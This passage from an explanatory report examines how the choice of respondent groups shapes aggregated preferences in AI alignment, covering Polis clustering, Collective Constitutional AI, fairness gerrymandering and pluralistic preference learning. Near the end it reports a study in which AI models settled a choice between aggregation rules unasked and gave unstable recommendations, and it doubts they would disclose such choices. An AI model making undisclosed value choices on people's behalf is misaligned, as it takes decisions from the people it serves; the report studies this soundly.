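Even with fixed groups, the two rules can disagree. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) imagine 100 people, split into groups of 70 and 30, of whom 60 approve of a statement. Remesh's rule gives the highest score if 42 approvers are in the large group and 18 in the small one, so that the approval rate is 60% in both. The product is highest if 30 approvers are in each, so that everyone in the small group approves but only 43% of the large one does. A designer who had settled on the groups could therefore still affect the ranking by choosing the rule.

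### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, partly on a *constitution*, a written list of principles. During training, a model compares two responses and judges which better follows a given principle. Anthropic's employees had compiled the existing constitution, and the company wanted to see what the public would write instead.

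The experiment that Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* involved each of Baum's decisions. On standing, they recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI because earlier participants had been confused. For measurement, they asked people to vote on short statements. The organizers supplied 21 examples and participants added 1,127 statements. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they judged irrelevant or impossible, leaving 275. For aggregation, they used Polis's standard method, which found two opinion groups.

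The researchers then ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The last statement included scored about 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches this score if about 85% of each group agrees with it. If only 72% of one group agrees, the statement falls short even if everyone in the other group agrees.

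This kept statements on which the groups disagreed from becoming principles. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the same experiment, gives examples, including one statement that would put the common good before individual rights and another that would put individual liberty before collective welfare.

For most statements, the grouping probably made little difference. Huang and colleagues measured division by subtracting the gap between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes from 1. The median was 0.25, so on a typical statement one side led by about 75 percentage points. A statement that nearly everyone likes will score well however respondents are grouped. The grouping matters more for statements that are close to the cut-off or that divide people. Huang and colleagues published the anonymized votes and their code, so others can rank the statements again with different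 groups.

Changes to the list can affect how a model behaves. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, religion and disability.

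Both were small research models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which the company says plays a crucial role in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that people at Anthropic and several Claude models were among its authors, and that external reviewers also contributed.

### What the clusters depend on

In the 2023 experiment, an algorithm sorted respondents into opinion groups, and the organizers used its standard settings. This makes it harder to aim for a particular result than if they had sorted people by hand. But the groups still depend on human decisions, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says there is no one right way to find them.

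Polis begins with a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass". It then uses principal component analysis to find the two combinations of statements that best capture the differences between participants, and uses them as the axes of a map. People who voted alike end up close together on the map.

Next, an algorithm called *k-means* divides the people on the map into a chosen number of groups. It places one centre for each group, then repeatedly assigns each person to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the middle of its members, until the groups stop changing. Polis tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the one with the highest *silhouette coefficient*, which measures how similar people are to their own group compared with the other groups.

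The groups depend first on which statements people vote on. Suppose blocs B and C agree about privacy but disagree about free speech. If most of the statements concern privacy, B and C will look like one group, and rule X will win in the earlier example. If most concern free speech, the algorithm is more likely to separate them, and Y will win. Organizers influence this balance by writing the opening statements and moderating, even if they never change the clustering software. Participants also influence it by adding statements. In the 2023 experiment, Huang and colleagues doubted that the opening statements had much effect, because there were so many others by the end.

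Few people vote on every statement, so Polis replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. This makes people who voted rarely look more moderate than they may be. To compensate, Polis moves them away from the centre of the map, and it leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. Small and colleagues call this minimum somewhat arbitrary. They also reported a bug in the correction for missing votes, which treated statements that moderators had removed as if people had voted on them. In heavily moderated conversations, this almost cancelled the correction. An error of this kind could unintentionally change the groups.

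The number of groups also matters. With two groups, the three blocs cannot all be separate. The silhouette coefficient gives a principled way to choose the number, but it measures how compact and well separated the clusters are on the map, not whether a small minority has interests that need protecting.

Another clustering method could draw different boundaries on the same map. The Computational Democracy Project describes k-means as old, simple and limited in the patterns it can find, but predictable and easy to interpret. The project's page *Opinion Group* also mentions defining groups by people's answers to a few selected statements instead of by clustering. The project acknowledges that group-informed consensus can vary significantly with the groups.

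Blair and colleagues found an example in a survey from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters marked every candidate they approved of. Of these voters, 47% approved of the centrist François Bayrou, and his supporters had a wide range of other preferences. But when the researchers clustered the voters as Polis does and multiplied the clusters' approval rates, Bayrou came 11th out of 12. Arlette Laguiller, whose supporters were much more alike, came first. Two other scores, which average over many ways of dividing the voters, both put Bayrou first.

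They also tested the effect of missing votes by hiding some answers and comparing the new ranking with the original. The Polis method became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half of the answers were visible. When the researchers imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show people, and left very few answers visible, the new rankings tended to run in the opposite direction to the originals. They suspect the clustering step is the cause, because every later step depends on a single set of groups.

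In the 2023 experiment, the average participant voted on only about one in eight of the statements that passed moderation. The French surveys show that Polis can give unstable rankings even when everyone uses it as intended. But they had 12 and 16 candidates instead of hundreds of statements, so we cannot infer from them how reliable the public constitution's ranking was.

### Groups defined in advance

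A designer can avoid these problems by naming the groups before anyone answers, as Remesh usually does. In one project for peacebuilders, the groups were Israelis and Palestinians. People can then see and challenge the choice of groups, whereas few participants could check a clustering algorithm. But someone still has to decide which differences count. Grouping people only by nationality would hide a disagreement between, say, religious and secular people within both groups.

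The designer also has to decide how much each group counts. WeBuildAI, a system for the charity 412 Food Rescue, helps decide which organization should receive each food donation. Procaccia (2026) describes it in a university lecture, *Social Choice and AI*. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, and the software used their choices to learn a model of each person's priorities. When a donation arrives, the models rank the recipients on the participants' behalf, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

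The participants were three employees of the charity, six donors, eight recipient organizations and six volunteers. If each of the 23 had one vote, the employees would have 13% of the votes and the recipients 35%. If each group had equal weight instead, the employees and the recipients would each have 25%, and one employee would count for as much as about 2.7 recipients. Merging the donors and volunteers into a single group of "supporters" would then reduce their combined share from a half to a third.

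International surveys involve the same choice when researchers average the answers within each country and then average the countries. Suppose 70% of people in a country of 100 million want an AI system to follow some rule, but only 20% do in a country of one million. The average of the two countries is 45%, so the rule appears to lack majority support, although almost 70% of all the people want it. Weighting by population would bring the result back to almost 70% but give the smaller country very little influence. With equal weights, the result depends on where borders are drawn, as it does in the United Nations. If the smaller country split in half and nobody changed their mind, support for the rule would fall from 45% to 37%.

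## Evidence on grouping in AI training, and possible safeguards

No known study shows anyone deliberately steering an AI model by regrouping respondents. Researchers also have not run the cleanest test, which would group the same respondents in several ways, keep their answers fixed, and train a model on each grouping. The evidence so far comes from experiments that change something closely related, such as whose ratings a model learns from.

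### Models trained on different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained seven small language models further on one group's ratings at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. They also varied the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement. Another AI model, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the results:

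| Change in the training data | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
| Every rating instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 |

Models trained on liberals' ratings also scored about 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar. These comparisons replace one group entirely with the other, so a developer who kept both groups and only changed their weights would presumably see a smaller effect.

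How raters' disagreements were handled mattered more. About three people rated each response, and a majority vote discards the dissenter's rating, as a district in a two-tier election discards the losing side's votes. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping them all. Like majority voting, averaging leaves one rating per response, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain why majority voting did worse. The amount of data may explain the poor result from keeping only unanimously rated responses, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses.

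Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four models to answer the way 13 groups do in American opinion surveys. On questions where the groups differed, a model trained with the most effective of the three methods chose its own group's most common answer 41% of the time, up from 29% before training. It chose another group's answer 28% of the time.

How often the grouping could matter depended on how people were divided. Democrats and Republicans had different most common answers on 939 of the 1,065 training questions, while men and women did on only 450. The same amount of training also helped some groups more than others. Models started closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans', and training roughly doubled that gap.

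To get large enough groups, Zhao and colleagues merged survey categories. Divorced, separated and widowed people became one group, and independents joined the party they leaned towards. Training then used only each group's most common answer. Suppose 60 divorced people prefer answer A to B by 40 to 20, while 30 widowed people prefer B by 22 to 8. Together they prefer A by 48 to 42, so the model learns to reject B, which most widowed people chose. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that merging hides such differences, but they did not train models on other categories to measure the effect.

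### Random groups as a control

Any two sets of respondents will differ a little by chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest controlling for this by also training models on random pseudo-groups of respondents, but they did not do so. Without that control, we can't tell how much of a model's change comes from the group's identity and how much from other properties of the group's answers, such as how divided its members are.

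Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, did use random groups, but to study people's ratings rather than trained models. Their polarization score runs from 0, when ratings cluster around one value, to 1, when ratings form separate, equally high peaks. In a simulated example, ratings of a misogynistic comment score 0.62 overall, but 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. Gender therefore seems to explain much of the split.

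To rule out chance, the program repeatedly divides the same raters at random into groups of the original sizes. If 80 men and 20 women rated the comments, each random division also has groups of 80 and 20. The group's score is then

(polarization within the group − average polarization in random groups) / (1 − average polarization in random groups).

In four datasets of ratings for toxicity or hate speech, groupings by gender and ethnicity differed most consistently from random groupings. Most of the differences were modest. In one dataset the scores were 0.028 for men and −0.025 for women, and in another they were 0.091 for men and −0.244 for women. The direction of the differences is hard to interpret because a negative score means, by the formula, that a group is more united than a random one, but the paper's explanation gives the opposite meaning. The direction also varied for African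 American raters, whose scores were positive in two datasets and negative in a third.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 raters per comment are enough for a fairly reliable result, but many datasets have only three to five. For every comment in the two datasets with 70 or more, they could find a group with no internal polarization just by drawing groups at random. This is a good reason to distrust groups chosen after the ratings are collected, because someone who searches long enough will usually find one that seems to explain the disagreement.

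However, grouping can't reveal a disagreement if raters never see the answers they disagree about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in the values they wanted a chatbot's answers to reflect. But when 21 models each produced four answers to a prompt, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

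### Fair to every listed group

Developers also group people when they check whether a system treats everyone fairly. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a system that passes the check for every listed group but treats people who belong to some combination of those groups very differently. They call this *fairness gerrymandering*, whether or not it is intentional.

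Suppose a system decides on 200 job applicants and accepts these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| White | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The system accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants. But it accepts every Black man and white woman, and rejects every Black woman and white man.

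*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) connects the problem with *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. The court would not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge worried about a proliferation of protected classes. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can also produce uneven outcomes across combinations of attributes, even in some cases where the measured disparity was low.

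Kearns and colleagues propose checking every group that a simple rule can define from protected attributes such as race and gender. The groups may overlap, so nobody has to choose a single partition. For each one, the auditor calculates

violation = the group's share of the population × the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate.

For Black women in the table, the violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. No group's violation may exceed a chosen limit. The formula gives less weight to small groups because their rates are harder to estimate. But this means that even if the system never accepted anyone from a group that made up 1% of applicants, that group's violation would be only 0.005.

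Checking whether a system is fair to every possible set of people would be pointless, since any imperfect system is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Someone still has to decide which attributes define the groups to check and how to combine them.

### The cost of the audit

Twenty yes-or-no attributes give more than a million combinations. Kearns and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of attributes, but the computation can be very hard. Their proposed audit looks for a simple rule that predicts the system's decisions from protected attributes. If a rule does this better than chance, the people it picks out are a group that the system treats differently. Finding the best such rule is a standard machine learning problem called *agnostic learning*. Nobody knows a fast method that always solves it, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice.

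Kearns and colleagues tested the idea by predicting which of 1,994 American communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime. One program generated predictors, and another used 18 attributes, most of them related to race, to search for the group with the most unequal rate of false alarms. The first program then generated a new predictor with a penalty for that inequality. The process usually converged after several thousand rounds. The most accurate predictors had an error rate of about 12% and a fairness violation of 0.025. Reducing the violation to zero raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for predicting low crime everywhere.

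Hsu and colleagues later found the first efficient audit with a guarantee for a special case, where the attributes follow a bell curve and a straight cut through the centre defines each group. Such a cut always puts half the population in the group, so the guarantee doesn't cover small minorities. They prove, under common cryptographic assumptions, that no fast method can guarantee a useful audit for cuts elsewhere. They also warn that the usual shortcuts have no guarantee, so an audit that uses them may find no harmed group even when one exists.

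Other researchers work on *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be reliable within every group. For example, among people in any group who receive a 70% prediction, about 70% should have the predicted outcome. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) present a version for very large systems. They argue that companies rarely used earlier methods partly because someone had to list the groups by hand. The method in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) checks every possible subgroup in a dataset, but withholds a prediction where it cannot satisfy them all.

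Outsiders may have the harder task here. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring how far an existing predictor falls short can take more computation than training a good one.

### Fixing the groups in advance

If developers announce the groups before anyone answers, they can't search the answers for a grouping that gives the result they want. This takes little effort and makes later changes easy to notice. But developers may still use earlier surveys to guess how each group will answer, as mapmakers do with past elections. Groups fixed in advance can also fail to match the disagreement that turns out to matter.

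To use such groups, organizers must collect personal information that few datasets of AI ratings include. Matching the population's totals may also not be enough. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares two ways of choosing raters who match demographic targets. A lottery that gives people with rare combinations of attributes a realistic chance of selection produced the better results.

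Groups are harder to predict when organizers announce a clustering algorithm instead of a list of groups. Polis, for instance, updates its groups as votes arrive and starts each calculation from the previous result. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, recalculated the groups from the final votes with the same settings. The number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations where recalculation was possible, rising in 33 and falling in nine. Organizers who want a reproducible result would have to fix the starting point of the calculation as well as its settings.

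### Publishing results under many groupings

Developers could also report how the outcome varies across many groupings, as analysts do with ensembles of electoral maps. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) similarly varies the weights, testing its method with groups weighted by population, equally, and inversely to population.

For a ranking of statements, this takes little more than a few extra calculations. Comparing finished models takes more computation because each grouping may need its own training run. Outsiders can repeat the analysis only if they have each person's answers, and detailed answers may identify people even without their names.

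Deciding which groupings to include is harder. Random groupings are a good control for chance but a poor test of whether a method protects minorities. In the three-bloc example, random halves would usually hide bloc C's objection. An ensemble of maps reflects where people live and what the law requires, but no law defines an acceptable grouping of survey respondents. A more useful report would group respondents by each recorded attribute, by combinations of attributes, and by opinion clusters computed with different settings, and would show the least favourable results next to the average.

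### Methods without group labels

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, try to represent everyone using only the pooled comparisons. They treat people with the same favourite answer as a group, but don't need to know who belongs to which group.

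Here are two populations of 100 people who rank three answers:

| Ranking, best first | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 35 | 60 |
| C, B, A | 25 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 25 |

In the first population, B beats A by 60 to 40, and both beat C by 75 to 25. Standard training, taken to its limit, would produce a model that always gives answer B. Kim and colleagues instead look at each answer's worst result, which is 40% for A, 60% for B and 25% for C. People pick their favourite in every comparison, so an answer's worst result is the largest share of people who could have it as their favourite. These three maximum shares add up to 125%, so dividing each by 1.25 gives a model that chooses A 32% of the time, B 48% and C 20%. Each group of people with the same favourite then gets at least 80% of its proportional share.

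In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the worst-served group got about 49% of its share under the method, compared with nothing under two standard methods. But people preferred the method's recommendations to random ones only 60% of the time, down from 78%. In tests on a small language model, the method represented groups about as well as an ordinary one in two categories and slightly worse in a third, and it took more computation to train.

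*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also avoids group labels, partly because very small clusters contain too little data and large ones can hide differences within them. However, proportionality itself may be undesirable. If 5% of raters like a dangerous answer, a proportional chatbot would give it 5% of the time, when it shouldn't give it at all.

### Whether pooled comparisons reveal groups

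*Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, raises the more basic objection that when groups have conflicting preferences, no number of pooled comparisons can reveal both how large the groups are and what each one wants. If half the raters always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, the total is 50–50, just as it would be if nobody cared about length. In a simulation with two opposed groups, a model's error was about eight times as large for the groups' own preferences as for the pooled ones.

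The two populations in the table illustrate the objection. Every comparison gives the same total in both, but A is the favourite of 40 people in the first and 15 in the second. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't generally recover the true shares, so they guarantee a minimum for every set of shares that fits the data. In the second population, the 60 people who like B best still get 48%, which is 80% of their share. This addresses the problem of unknown group sizes, but only for groups defined by a favourite answer. The guarantee can't be used to judge whether the model serves a religious minority well, for example.

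Linking each person's comparisons would help more, because it would distinguish the two populations without asking anyone's race or religion. The 25 people who favour C prefer B to A in the first population and A to B in the second. Zhang and colleagues released a dataset with many conversations per participant, which makes this kind of analysis possible. However, linking requires more work from participants and makes their records harder to anonymize. *Position* recommends that researchers disclose the composition of the groups, the results within each group, how much the data leave undetermined, and how far the results depend on assumptions about the mixture.

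### Who should choose the groups

A developer might leave these choices to an AI model. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tests a simpler choice, in which a model must recommend one of five options that two people have rated. In one case, the first person gives option C a 1 and option D a 4, while the second gives C a 9 and D a 4. Adding the ratings favours C by 10 to 8, while max–min, which ranks options by their lower rating, favours D by 4 to 1.

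Du collected 18,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. When the two rules gave different results and nobody had told the models who should choose between them, the models made a recommendation at least 93% of the time. When users said they wanted to make that choice themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked. When users delegated it, the models always made a recommendation, but they picked the option with the highest total in anywhere from 41% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and the data. Repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases, although all three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use.

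The experiment involved only two people and a choice between rules, so it is indirect evidence about grouping. But it gives little reason to expect that a model would choose groups consistently or mention that it had made a choice. Developers should therefore say explicitly who chooses the groups.

As Seth Baum's argument implies, the respondents' combined answers can't settle who should choose the groups. Developers have an interest in the result, as legislators do when they draw their own districts. It would be sensible for an independent body to fix the main groups, weights and settings before the answers arrive, and for someone other than the developer to run the audit. Participants should still be able to name more groups for the audit afterwards. They may notice a harm that nobody anticipated, as the women who sued General Motors did, and adding a group to an audit doesn't change how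 anyone's answers count.
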